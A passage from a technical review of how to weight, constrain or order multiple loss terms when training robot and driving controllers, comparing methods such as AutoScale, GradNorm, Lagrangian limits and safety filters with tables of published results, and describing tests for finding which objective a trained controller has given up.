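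In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) studied which fixed weights to use. They tried a range of weights for pairs of image tasks on models of several widths and depths, and compared each joint model with single-output baselines of the same size. They tuned the learning rate and other settings for the baselines and reused them for the joint models, so any bias favored the baselines. Equal weights were rarely the best, even when the final score was the average of the two training losses.

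Weights that did well on a small model usually also did well on larger ones of the same type. This lets a designer search with less compute, but it does not rule out the sudden switches that Gu and colleagues found in language models, where the threshold moved with model size. A designer who searches on a small model should still test the chosen weights and nearby values at full size.

AutoScale tries to find good fixed weights within one run. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the best fixed weights made the outputs' weighted gradients similar in length and gave them a low condition number. This number is 1 when the weighted gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and it rises as one dominates or two become nearly parallel. During the first fifth of training, AutoScale recalculates the weights every 50 steps to keep the condition number low. It then averages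 the last ten sets of weights and uses that average for the rest of the run.

The table shows results on NYUv2, a collection of indoor images. Each network labels every pixel and estimates its depth and which way the surface faces. Higher scores are better for labelling, and lower scores for the other two.

| Method | Labelling score | Depth error | Surface direction error | Seconds per training step |
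|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per output | 40.14 | 0.61 | 24.10° | not given |
| Equal weights | 40.89 | 0.52 | 27.26° | 0.369 |
| Best of 20 fixed sets | 44.25 | 0.52 | 24.42° | 0.369 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 41.74 | 0.51 | 26.07° | 0.371 |
| GradNorm | 40.77 | 0.52 | 27.63° | 0.912 |
| MGDA | 32.20 | 0.55 | 23.97° | 0.610 |
| PCGrad | 42.03 | 0.54 | 26.48° | 0.601 |
| AutoScale | 42.32 | 0.50 | 25.12° | 0.562 |

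MGDA sacrificed labelling, while GradNorm, PCGrad and uncertainty weighting all sacrificed surface direction. Murthy and colleagues also found that MGDA lost labelling accuracy on these images, so the result is probably not specific to one implementation. GradNorm's results are less consistent. In Chen and colleagues' original experiments on the same collection, with a different network, GradNorm kept surface direction almost as accurate as a network trained on that output alone.

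The best fixed weights did better than AutoScale on two of the three outputs, but finding them took 20 training runs, while AutoScale took one. Picking the best of 20 also rewards lucky runs. On nuScenes, a driving dataset where each run took 156 hours, a search of that size would take 3,120 hours. AutoScale came within half a percent of the searched weights there on both map labelling and object detection. Yang and colleagues judged the weights by the average percentage change across outputs, so the link between balanced gradients and good weights holds for a designer who gives the same percentage change equal value on every output, but may not hold for one who cares ten times as much about braking.

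Two papers from 2026 address the related problem that many methods respond to the scale of each loss. Murthy and colleagues divide each output's gradient by its length before adding the gradients. Applying an increasing function to a loss, such as squaring a positive loss, changes only the length of its gradient, so the division cancels the effect. The simplest version of their method amounts to GradNorm with α set to 0. In that version, an output that has almost finished learning has as much influence on the update as one that has hardly started.

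They tested it on a simulated robot arm with ten tasks, then distorted the reward for one task at a time. In one case, the reward r became (5 + r)⁴, which turns a reward of 10 into 50,625. The table shows the share of tasks the arm completed, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | Original rewards | "Reach" distorted | "Open window" distorted | "Insert peg" distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
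| Equal weights | 85% | 48% | 20% | 23% |
| Uncertainty weighting | 83% | 65% | training failed | 42% |
| Normalised gradients | 89% | 85% | 92% | 70% |

With the original rewards, four other automatic methods had success rates of 92 to 97 percent, higher than normalised gradients. The new method therefore helps when rewards are badly scaled but does worse than these alternatives when the scales are reasonable. Murthy and colleagues took each method's settings from earlier papers, and the only fixed weights they tested were equal ones. They did not test the obvious remedy of dividing the distorted reward by its typical spread.

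Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, require that changing the units of a loss not change the result. They measure how far a network is from Pareto optimal by the largest improvement that another set of parameters could make on every output at once, and they train the network to reduce this figure toward zero. They prove that the method meets the requirement only if it compares the logarithms of the losses. In their tests, all the methods for combining losses used the same pretrained image network, with the competing methods at their published settings.

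On street scenes, equal weights gave a labelling score of 88.2 and a relative depth error of 41.3, while SIMS gave 87.9 and 24.9. Minimising the geometric mean of the losses, a much simpler method, gave 87.8 and 25.9. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of the losses' logarithms, which is also the basis of uncertainty weighting, so most of the gain seems to come from the logarithm. Chen and colleagues did not include tuned fixed weights, and a higher weight on depth might have reduced the depth error as much.

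### Many trade-offs from one training run

A sweep takes a lot of training because every set of weights needs its own network. *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) describes how to train one network for all of them. For each training example, the script draws random loss weights, uses them in the loss and gives them to the network as an input. After training, the user sets that input to choose a trade-off. A single image-compression network trained this way could cover a wide range of trade-offs between file size and quality. Leng and colleagues apply the same principle to a humanoid whose operator can change the reward weights while it walks.

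For the miniature car, the designer would feed w_s and w_v to the network, train it once, and then drive it in a simulator with 20 settings of the weights. The designer could then compare lane departures and collisions across the settings, without guessing the weights before training.

*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) splits the network in two to make this more reliable. The early layers compute features without receiving the loss weights. A small added layer then scales and shifts each feature according to the weights, and the remaining layers produce the outputs. The later part learns more slowly so that the shared features can keep up.

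The method adds almost no parameters or training time. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, it added 672 parameters to a network of 17.5 million, and training took as long as it did with equal weights. MGDA and GradNorm each took three times as long for a single trade-off, and PCGrad took 9.8 times as long because Celik and colleagues retrained it for five trade-offs.

The quality of the trade-offs varied more. One test measured how well each method balanced a face classifier's accuracy against fairness between groups, using the share of the possible area that the method's front covered. On new images, the split network covered 70 to 73 percent, compared with 18 percent for an earlier single-network method. But Celik and colleagues got 71 percent from an ordinary classifier by adjusting only its decision thresholds after training. On a set of criminal records, the adjusted classifier did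 better than the split network.

Celik and colleagues prove that the weighted gradients cancel at every trade-off the method finds. The proof assumes that one set of shared features is optimal for all weights. No such set exists for the network with two uncorrelated outputs and one hidden unit, because the best hidden unit changes completely with the weights. A designer whose outputs compete strongly for shared features should therefore train a separate network at the chosen weights and check whether it does better.

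### A guide to choosing a method

The number of outputs matters because each added output multiplies the size of a full grid. With five values for each ratio of weights, two outputs need 5 training runs, four need 125 and seven need 15,625. For larger problems, Royer and colleagues suggest population-based training, which trains several networks side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst ones with altered copies of the best.

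| Are the priorities known? | Outputs | Affordable training runs | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, as tolerances or measured harm | Any number | 1 to 3 | Fixed weights calculated from the tolerances |
| No, but people can compare finished behaviour | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | One network that takes the weights as an input |
| No, but people can compare finished behaviour | 2 or 3 | 10 or more | A sweep of fixed weights, on a smaller network if necessary |
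| No, but a closed-loop score exists | 5 or more | Dozens | Population-based search using that score |
| No | Any number | 1 | Normalised targets with AutoScale or uncertainty weighting |
| They change during use | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | One network that takes the weights as an input |

The suggestions for controllers rest on indirect evidence, because all the comparisons above, except the one with the simulated robot arm, measured errors on recorded data. None of these methods can enforce a hard limit on an objective.

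If the priorities are unknown and there is time for a second run, an automatic method can supply starting weights. Chen and colleagues averaged the weights from a GradNorm run and trained a new network with those averages fixed. The new network did about as well as the GradNorm one, with slightly better labelling and surface direction and slightly worse depth. The designer can convert such averages into tolerances, correct any that look wrong for the machine, and use the resulting weights in the second run.

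## Use limits or a strict order where an objective must not give way

However large an objective's weight is, a large enough gain on other objectives can outweigh a loss on it. Suppose a driving reward subtracts 100 for a collision and adds 1 for the time saved by driving faster on each trip. If driving faster raises the probability of a collision per trip by p, it adds 100p to the average collision penalty, so it increases the total reward whenever p is below 1 percent. At 0.5 percent, the faster controller earns a higher average reward and has 5,000 more collisions per million trips. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the break-even point to 0.01 percent but does not remove it.

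*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that no single reward can satisfy its "Safety First" axiom, which requires any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, to be worse than every safe outcome. Suppose two safe outcomes are worth 1 and 0, and the unsafe one is worth −M. A gamble that yields the unsafe outcome with probability p and the better safe outcome otherwise is worth 1 − p(1 + M). For any finite M, this is above 0 when p is small enough, so the gamble beats the safe outcome worth 0, which violates the axiom.

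Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also argue in *Position* that lowering a weight can relax a safety requirement while looking like ordinary tuning, whereas anyone can see that a stated limit has changed. A designer who cannot accept trading one objective for another can set a limit, put the objectives in a strict order, or correct the network's commands before they reach the motors.

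### A limit that finds its own weight

With a limit, training minimises one loss, L_1, while keeping another, L_2, at or below a value c. The tolerances used in Bryson's rule can serve as limits directly. The script minimises L_1 + λ(L_2 − c) and keeps adjusting the multiplier λ:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η (L_2 − c))

The multiplier λ rises while L_2 is above the limit and falls while L_2 is below it, but never drops below zero. The step size η sets how fast λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation".

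In a made-up example, a robot pushes with effort a. Its tracking error is (1 − a)², its energy use is a², and the energy limit is 0.25. For a given multiplier λ, the best effort is 1/(1 + λ). In the table, λ starts at 0 and changes with a step size of 2. This assumes the script finds the best effort before each update. Real scripts usually alternate between small updates to the network and small updates to λ.

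| Iteration | λ | Effort | Energy | Energy minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 1.19 |

After further updates, λ settles at 1, where the effort is 0.5 and the energy is exactly 0.25. A fixed weight of 1 on energy would give the same controller, so the final multiplier is a weight learned in training. It is also the rate at which tracking error trades against the energy limit, so loosening the limit by 0.01 would lower the error by about 0.01. With a limit of 0.04, λ would settle at 4.

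A fixed weight is the special case in which η is zero. Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with a multiplier updated with step size η, on a small classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, as fixed weights and as step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average within a percentage point of the target, but none of the fixed weights did. Accuracy was 84 percent at the target, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier added about 5 percent to the training time.

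Good weights also transfer poorly between tasks. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest fixed multiplier that kept the reward above 75 percent of its unpenalised level ranged from 1 to 30 across five simulated tasks.

A limit can also reach compromises that no weighted sum selects. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with the losses cos x and sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. If sin x may not exceed 0.5, the best choice is x = 0.52, where cos x is 0.87. Minimizing a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on cos x, instead gives x = π/2 when the weight on sin x is below 1, which makes sin x twice the limit, and x = 0 when it is above 1, which makes sin x zero but raises cos x to its maximum of 1.

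### A humanoid with an energy limit

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a walking controller for BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall, with limits on motor energy and on asymmetry between left and right. For comparison, they trained controllers with energy as a penalty in the reward, at nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1. None gave a good balance, because low weights did not reduce energy use and high ones made the robot fall often.

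On the real robot, at about 0.12 m/s, the controller trained with a 2.5 W limit used 1.75 W on average. A controller with an energy penalty used 3.91 W, and a model predictive controller used 9.12 W.

The size of the gap is surprising, because a multiplier that has settled acts as a fixed weight, and one of the nine fixed weights might have come close to its value. Timing may explain part of the gap. The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot can begin to learn to walk before the energy penalty becomes large, whereas a fixed penalty applies in full from the start of training. Li and colleagues used the same order when they taught the DoubleBee robot to climb before penalising its energy use. Training with a penalty that rises on a fixed schedule would test this explanation.

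The designer still has to choose the limit. Huang and colleagues started from a penalty-trained controller that used about 100 J in 24 seconds, tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J, and chose 60 J, an average of 2.5 W. Choosing a limit also takes a search, but over values an engineer can interpret. The step size needed little tuning, since energy use ended near 60 J with step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

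A controller that meets a limit in training may exceed it elsewhere. Huang and colleagues set power limits of 2.5, 2.9 and 3.3 W for target speeds of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 m/s, and the controllers met all three in the simulator used for training. In a second simulator, Gazebo, they exceeded the limits at the two higher speeds by about 2 and 5 percent. A designer should therefore train with a stricter limit than the machine has to meet.

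### Multipliers that grow or swing

Some limits are impossible to meet. If the robot in the made-up example could not move on less than 0.3 units of energy, a limit of 0.25 would leave an excess of at least 0.05. The multiplier would rise by at least 0.1 at every update, and the tracking error would count for less and less. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for a multiplier that never stops growing, because it often means that its limit is infeasible. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* caps the multiplier, which prevents runaway growth, but a multiplier that stays at its cap acts as a fixed weight, and other terms can outweigh it.

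Oscillation is a more common problem. Degrave and Korshunova (2021) explain how it arises in *How We Can Make Machine Learning Algorithms Tunable*. The multiplier grows while L_2 breaks the limit and is still large when L_2 meets it, so training pushes L_2 lower than necessary. The multiplier then falls to zero, the limit no longer affects training, and the cycle starts again. In the made-up example, λ settles for step sizes below 8, but above 8 it keeps jumping from one side of 1 to the other.

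To fix this, they recommend damping, which adds to the multiplier an amount proportional to the current violation. The weight on L_2 then drops as soon as the violation ends. Damping changes how quickly training settles, but not the solution it reaches. In the example with cos x and sin x, the plain update never settles, but Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent correction and found the correct solution at all eight limits they tried. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the multiplier as a feedback controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, though its tests are all in simulation.

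Training also becomes harder as the number of limits grows. Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance to the two they already had. With all five limits, the robot fell much sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tested met the self-collision limit. They had based the new limits on values the two-limit controller already achieved, so a controller that roughly met all five existed, but training failed to find it. They suggest that the robot's sensor data made self-collisions hard to predict and that large differences in scale between the limited quantities unbalanced the training.

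*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes an alternative that works with many limits. When the robot breaks a limit, the simulator ends the attempt with some probability, so the robot loses the reward it could still have earned. This needs no multipliers, but the network learns nothing from a limit until the robot has broken it. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) instead uses a penalty that starts to rise before the robot reaches the limit.

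### Limits that hold only on average

The limits in constrained reinforcement learning usually apply to an average over many attempts, so a controller can meet a limit and still be dangerous in some situations. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 trips and 2 percent of trips pass through a difficult junction. A controller that never collides anywhere else can meet the limit while colliding on 5 percent of its trips through the junction.

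The designer can give the junction its own limit or let the multiplier vary with the situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to produce a multiplier for every state, but also reports that such a network makes oscillation worse and can penalise safe states close to a hazard. In *EigenSafe* (2025), a single multiplier grew large enough to enforce the safety constraints, even though in theory it should vary by state and action. It is therefore reasonable to start with a single multiplier and test the known dangerous situations separately.

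Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best controller under an average limit may have to act at random. If a shortcut leads to a collision on 1 percent of the trips that use it and the limit is 0.5 percent of all trips, the controller earns the highest reward by taking the shortcut on a random half of its trips.

### Limits that tighten during training

When nobody knows what limits are achievable, the training script can set them, as in *M-HOF-Opt* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Each limit starts slightly below its loss's initial value. After every pass through the data, the script compares each loss with its limit, smooths the difference over time and multiplies the loss's weight by an exponential function of the result. The weight grows while the loss is above its limit and shrinks once the loss is below it, which gives the other losses more influence on training. When all the losses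 are within their limits and the main loss is at its lowest so far, the script lowers the limits to the current values.

Sun and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier with six loss terms on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then having it classify sketches. Accuracy varied widely with the choice of fixed weights and much less with the starting weights and settings of M-HOF-Opt. But for two of the fixed weights they tried values of 1, 1,001 and 100,001, a range so wide that some poor results were almost certain.

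After several rounds of tightening, the limits became too hard to meet and the losses oscillated around them. Sun and colleagues therefore keep the network from the last time the limits tightened. The final limits depend on how training goes rather than on what the machine needs, so an objective that must not give way should have a fixed limit of its own.

### A strict order

A strict, or lexicographic, order ranks controllers by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. The invented controllers below show how it differs from a penalty and a limit. The penalised cost is the trip time in minutes plus 100 times the probability of a collision.

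| Controller | Collision probability per trip | Trip time | Penalised cost | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | 16 min | 16.10 | Strict order |
| B | 0.15% | 14 min | 14.15 | Limit of 0.2% |
| C | 0.50% | 13 min | 13.50 | Penalty of 100 |

To train in a strict order, the script can remove any part of the lower objective's update that would harm the higher one. If the safety update is (1, 0) and the speed update is (−3, 4), the script reduces the speed update to (0, 4). Only speed gives way here, whereas PCGrad makes each objective give way to the other. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which uses projections of this kind, argues that searching the Pareto front for the strictly ordered solution is inefficient because it requires a dense and accurate sample of the front.

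A strict order, applied literally, may never use lower objectives such as trip time, because two controllers almost never have exactly the same collision rate. It would take roughly 80,000 test trips with each controller to tell A from B reliably, and even then A's small advantage would outweigh any delay. A car that never left its parking space would rank above all three controllers. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar failure in practice, where controllers trained with earlier methods sometimes never reached the goal.

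The usual remedy is to treat controllers within a set tolerance as tied. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, A and B tie on safety, and B ranks higher because its time is better. A threshold has much the same effect. The script trains on the higher-priority objective alone until it meets the threshold, then on the lower-priority one. Degrave and Korshunova warn that this can leave the network at a point where the second loss has almost no gradient, and that each return to the first objective can undo progress on the second. When Huang and colleagues tried an algorithm of this type on BRUCE, it met both limits but its training was unstable.

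### A softer priority for a whole-body robot

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Omni-Directional Task Space Pose Tracking*, built a priority into the reward by multiplication. Their robot has four legs with wheels and an arm, and has to bring its gripper to a target position and orientation. While the target is out of reach, the orientation hardly matters, so the reward is

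r_p + r_p r_o

where r_p and r_o approach 1 as the position and orientation errors approach zero. When r_p is 0.1, a perfect orientation adds only 0.1 to the reward, but when r_p is 0.9, it adds 0.9. This is a gradual form of paying one reward only when the robot earns another. A reward for smooth, stable motion multiplies both terms, which puts it above them in priority.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with a weighted sum whose weights they had tuned for 48 hours. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated trials with each controller. Every row except the first excludes failed trials.

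| Measure | Prioritised reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a fall or collision | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| Gripper position error | 0.022 m | 0.045 m |
| Gripper orientation error | 0.041 rad | 0.029 rad |
| Displacement of the wheels from their normal stance | 0.115 m | 0.393 m |
| Average power | 71 W | 65 W |

Stability and position improved, while orientation, the objective with the lowest priority, got worse. This is the expected effect of prioritizing, but the tuned weights were 3 for orientation and 2 for position, so part of the difference may come from those weights.

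The priority is also not strict. A position reward of 0.9 with an orientation reward of 0 gives a total of 0.9, while rewards of 0.6 and 1 give 1.2. Training can therefore sacrifice position for a large enough gain in orientation. The product saves tuning, but it does not protect an objective that must never give way.

### Filters that correct the network's commands

A safety filter, like the one in De Baecke and colleagues' pendulum controller, replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 9.5 m away, can brake at up to 6 m/s² and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to just under 1 m/s², the most that still allows the car to stop in time. The only safe command at the next step is full braking.

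In this example, a larger reward for speed cannot make the filter allow a collision, because the filter does not weigh one against the other. But it acts only at the last moment, so the ride may be very uncomfortable unless the network is also trained to slow down earlier.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the machine. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle. The filter also needs reliable measurements, and at least one safe command must always exist.

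The designer can change the limits without retraining the network. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) combines a learned controller for a legged robot with an optimiser that enforces constraints in order of priority, and the constraints can differ between training and deployment. After a change, the designer should repeat the closed-loop tests, since enforcing the new limits may put the robot in situations that did not occur in training.

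### When plain weights are still the better choice

Weights suit objectives that people are willing to trade off. Ramirez and colleagues recommend them for soft preferences, regularisation and measures with no clear threshold. Passenger comfort is a typical case, because a slightly rougher ride is slightly worse and no particular level of jerk separates acceptable from unacceptable. A limit would also not reward the controller for making the ride smoother than required.

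Most controllers need both limits and weights. Huang and colleagues set two limits for their humanoid, but its reward is still a weighted sum of twelve terms, including a self-collision penalty with a weight of 1. When they made self-collision a limit instead, the controller did not meet that limit and kept less well to its energy limit.

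## Find out which objective a trained controller has given up

When a trained controller does badly on one objective, the loss weights are only one possible cause. The network may be too small, the recordings may be inconsistent, the sensors may miss something the expert could see, or the errors may grow only once the controller acts on its own. Five tests separate these causes.

1. Report each output's error in physical units, by situation, beside a single-output baseline.
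2. Record each loss term's share of the gradient on the shared parameters, and the angles between the gradients.
3. Raise one weight, retrain with several random seeds, and tabulate every error.
4. Keep the weights fixed and widen the network, or train it for longer.
5. Run the controller in closed loop and label each failure by the objective it missed.

### Errors by situation, beside a baseline

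The first test produces a table with a row for each output in each situation, such as straight road and bends, or free motion and contact. An overall average can hide the error in the situation that matters. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that moves a bottle. The grasp has to be precise, but the gripper can carry the bottle along many paths, so most of the average error comes from motion that has little effect on success.

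Huang and colleagues had an AI agent mark the segments of each demonstration where success depends on precision, and counted only the errors in those segments. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success rate was −0.87 for this measure and −0.61 for the ordinary error. A correlation of −1 would mean that policies with lower error always had higher success rates. For five policies that differed only in their amount of training data, the correlation was −0.70 for the new measure and +0.90 for the ordinary error, which ranked the policies almost backwards.

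Some of the improvement may arise because the new measure also smooths the commands as the robot would and tolerates small differences in timing. The measure adds up the errors on all output dimensions, so a designer would need to compute it separately for each one to see which output has suffered.

The baseline column comes from training the same network on one output at a time. The designer should tune these baselines as carefully as the joint network and compare the two separately for each output. In the AutoScale experiments on indoor images, Yang and colleagues found that a network with equal weights was only 1 percent worse than the baselines on average. Its measures of surface direction were 19 percent worse, but gains in depth and labelling almost cancelled this decline in the average. They therefore also report the total of the declines alone, ignoring the gains.

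An output can beat its baseline and still be sacrificed, because joint training sometimes helps an output, as it did in PoseNet, and other weights might help it more. Royer and colleagues found that joint networks that beat their baselines on new data generally did not beat them on the training data, so the table should list errors on both.

### Gradient shares and angles

For the second test, the script computes the gradient g_i of each output's loss with respect to the shared parameters. An output's gradient share is

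w_i ‖g_i‖ / (w_1 ‖g_1‖ + w_2 ‖g_2‖ + …)

where the bars denote length. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is

g_i · g_j / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_j‖)

which is negative when the gradients conflict.

An output whose share of the gradient stays far below the others throughout training probably has too low an effective weight. This fits the finding behind AutoScale that good fixed weights make the gradients similar in length, while the angles between gradients showed no such link with performance. Some developers also use gradient size to set the weights. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a robot policy whose developers tuned the weights on its action and language losses to balance the two gradients.

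The designer should record shares and angles throughout training, because the final values can be misleading. At a minimum of the total loss, the weighted gradients of two competing outputs cancel, so they have equal lengths and opposite directions. Each share is then 50 percent and the cosine of the angle between them is −1, whether the weights are 1 to 1 or 100 to 1.

The unweighted gradients are more informative at that point, provided the script averages them as vectors over many batches so that random differences cancel. If both averages are close to zero, each output has reached its own optimum and the weights hardly matter. If both are clearly larger than the noise, each output could still improve, but the other would get worse. A penalty on large parameters also contributes to the balance, so the script should record its gradient too.

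### Gradient conflict as a warning sign

Many multi-task methods assume that conflicting gradients, meaning gradients with a negative cosine between them, cause poor results. Two unrelated gradients in a large network are nearly perpendicular and have a negative cosine about half the time, so a count of conflicts means little without a baseline.

*MorphAct* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) measured conflicts in a robot policy called π0.5, using demonstrations of 65 simple tasks. Gradients from two different tasks had a negative cosine in 48 percent of comparisons. For different recordings of the same task, the figure was 39 percent in the vision-language part of the network and 43 percent in the part that produces commands. In a second test, a training step on one task raised the loss on 22 to 46 of the other 64 tasks, with a median of 32. Chance would give 50 percent and 32 of 64, so the tasks look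 closer to unrelated than to opposed, although Liu and colleagues interpret the results as interference.

They also found that a single cosine for a whole network can hide conflicts in individual layers. In the vision-language part, contributions of opposite sign cancelled 36 percent of the total between tasks and 24 percent within a task. A designer who measures angles should therefore compute them for each group of layers and compare them with the angles between two halves of one output's data.

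Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for image networks in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*. On street scenes, the angles between two tasks' gradients stayed within the range of the angles between two images' gradients for the same task. On photographs of faces, gradient directions mostly differed more between tasks than between images. Gradient lengths differed more between tasks than between images in every experiment.

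Two studies found at most a weak link between gradient conflict and lost performance. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained three image-classification tasks alongside varying sets of other tasks. More conflict went with worse values on several measures of the training process but had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For one task, recognising types of fish, the set with the most conflict gave the best accuracy. *ForkMerge* (2023) also reports only a weak link, and finds that joint training can do more harm when the gradients agree closely.

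Royer and colleagues found that very frequent gradient conflicts usually went with poor models, such as those early in training. Below that level, the frequency of conflicts had no clear relation to model quality, and conflicts often became more common towards the end of training while the loss was still falling. This is expected if the outputs compete, because their gradients must oppose each other at the final trade-off.

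An output can also become less accurate when its objective doesn't strongly conflict with the others. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes a network whose tasks had nearly perpendicular gradients. Hardness had only about 800 examples, and as the number for electrical resistivity grew from 5,000 to 52,388, the R² for hardness fell from 0.87 to 0.67 (1 would be perfect). Resistivity probably had most of the influence on the shared parameters because it had far more data.

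The best evidence for angles comes from chemistry. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) trained networks on pairs of molecular properties and found a correlation of 0.71 between the cosine and the benefit of joint training. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3 percent on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8 percent. But this benefit is an average over both properties, so it does not show which one the network sacrificed.

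Zhang and Cheng also found that the cosine reflected the real relationship between two properties only if enough molecules had labels for both. When they reduced this overlap step by step, the cosine was unreliable below 30 percent overlap and reliable above 40 percent. A controller trained with a label for every output in every frame easily meets this condition, but one trained on a mixture of robots, each with some labels missing, may not.

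Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of conflict. *PiKE* (2025) counts a conflict only if a task's gradient opposes the total gradient, and reports that this rarely happens when training large language models. That definition is better for diagnosis, because two tasks' gradients can oppose each other while the combined step still improves both outputs.

None of these studies compares output channels of one controller, such as steering and speed. A low gradient share is a reason to test an output's weight first, and a negative cosine is a weaker reason, but neither can replace retraining.

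### Raise one weight and retrain

For the third test, the designer multiplies one weight by about four, changes nothing else, and retrains the network with several seeds. The table should include every output's error on both the training data and new data. A simple calculation shows whether one of these errors must rise or fall.

Let F be the total loss, including any penalty on large parameters. Let g be the gradient of L_i with respect to all the parameters, and let H be the curvature of F, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum, the gradient of F is zero. Raising w_i by a small amount δ adds δg to that gradient, and the parameters have to move by some Δθ to bring it back to zero:

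H Δθ + δ g = 0, so Δθ = −δ H⁻¹ g

The error L_i changes by g′Δθ, where the prime turns the column of numbers g into a row. Dividing by δ gives the rate

dL_i / dw_i = −g′ H⁻¹ g

A regular minimum is one where F curves upwards in every direction. H⁻¹ is then positive definite, so the rate is never positive. The rate is zero only if g is zero, in which case a higher weight would not reduce the output's loss.

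The earlier robot has tracking error (1 − a)² and energy use a². With both weights at 1, its tracking error is 0.25, g is −1 and H is 4, so the formula gives a rate of −0.25. It predicts that raising the tracking weight to 1.1 will lower the tracking error by 0.025, close to the actual drop of 0.023. If the weight is doubled to 2, the formula predicts an error of zero, but the actual error is 0.11. The formula is therefore reliable for the sign of a change, but not for the size of a large change.

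The sign also holds for large weight changes if training finds the lowest possible total both times. Suppose network A is best at the old weight and network B at the higher one. If B had the larger error on output i, raising that output's weight would increase B's total by more than A's. A's total was no higher than B's at the old weight, so it would be lower than B's at the higher weight, and B could not be the best there.

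Raising the weight on output i changes the error on another output j at the rate −g_j′ H⁻¹ g_i, which can be positive or negative. With three or more outputs, raising one weight may therefore improve a second output and harm a third, so the table has to include all the outputs.

If raising an output's loss weight increases that output's training error by more than the variation between seeds, the designer should suspect the optimiser. Training may have stopped too early or settled in a worse minimum, or the learning rate may be too high for the larger loss. The first remedy to try is retuning the learning rate at each weight.

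The choice of optimiser can make a large difference to the results. Elich and colleagues trained networks on street scenes with nine ways of combining the losses, using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For every run with stochastic gradient descent, at least one run with Adam did as well or better on every task and strictly better on at least one. A designer who had used only stochastic gradient descent might have mistaken poor training for a trade-off between objectives.

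Adam can also make a loss weight appear to have no effect. Elich and colleagues prove that Adam's gradient rescaling cancels a constant factor on a loss in the layers used only for that output. The weight then affects training only through the shared layers, so if those are frozen, even a hundredfold increase may change almost nothing.

The formula doesn't cover errors on new data, where raising an output's weight can increase that output's error if the network starts to memorise its training examples. In another of their translation experiments, Xin and colleagues paired French with Romanian, which had only 610,000 examples. Better French meant worse Romanian on the training data, but on new text a mixture of about 3 to 7 was best for both languages.

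### Widen the network or train it for longer

The fourth test is to widen the network while keeping the loss weights fixed. If the wider network closes the gap to the baselines on several outputs, the original was too small to fit them all, as in the small linear network with fewer hidden units than outputs. The baselines have to be widened too, because otherwise an improvement that comes from size alone will look like a benefit of joint training.

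Royer and colleagues found that as models grew, joint training tended to improve relative to equally large baselines. For one pair of datasets, photographs and sketches, it went from worse than the baselines to better. The share of conflicting gradients hardly depended on model size. In tests on indoor scenes, the learning rate accounted for 27 times as much of the variance in that share as network width did. Gradient angles therefore cannot show whether a network is too small.

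Longer training shows whether an output is learning slowly or has stopped improving, but the loss can be a misleading measure of improvement. Diffusion Policy, one of the policies in Cowling's study, learns to remove noise that the training script adds to recorded commands, so its loss measures how well it removes that noise. With 200 demonstrations, training for ten times as many steps lowered the error of the commands it produces by 29 percent, while its loss on the same held-out demonstrations rose almost fivefold. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended the run after a tenth of the training.

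### Run the controller in closed loop

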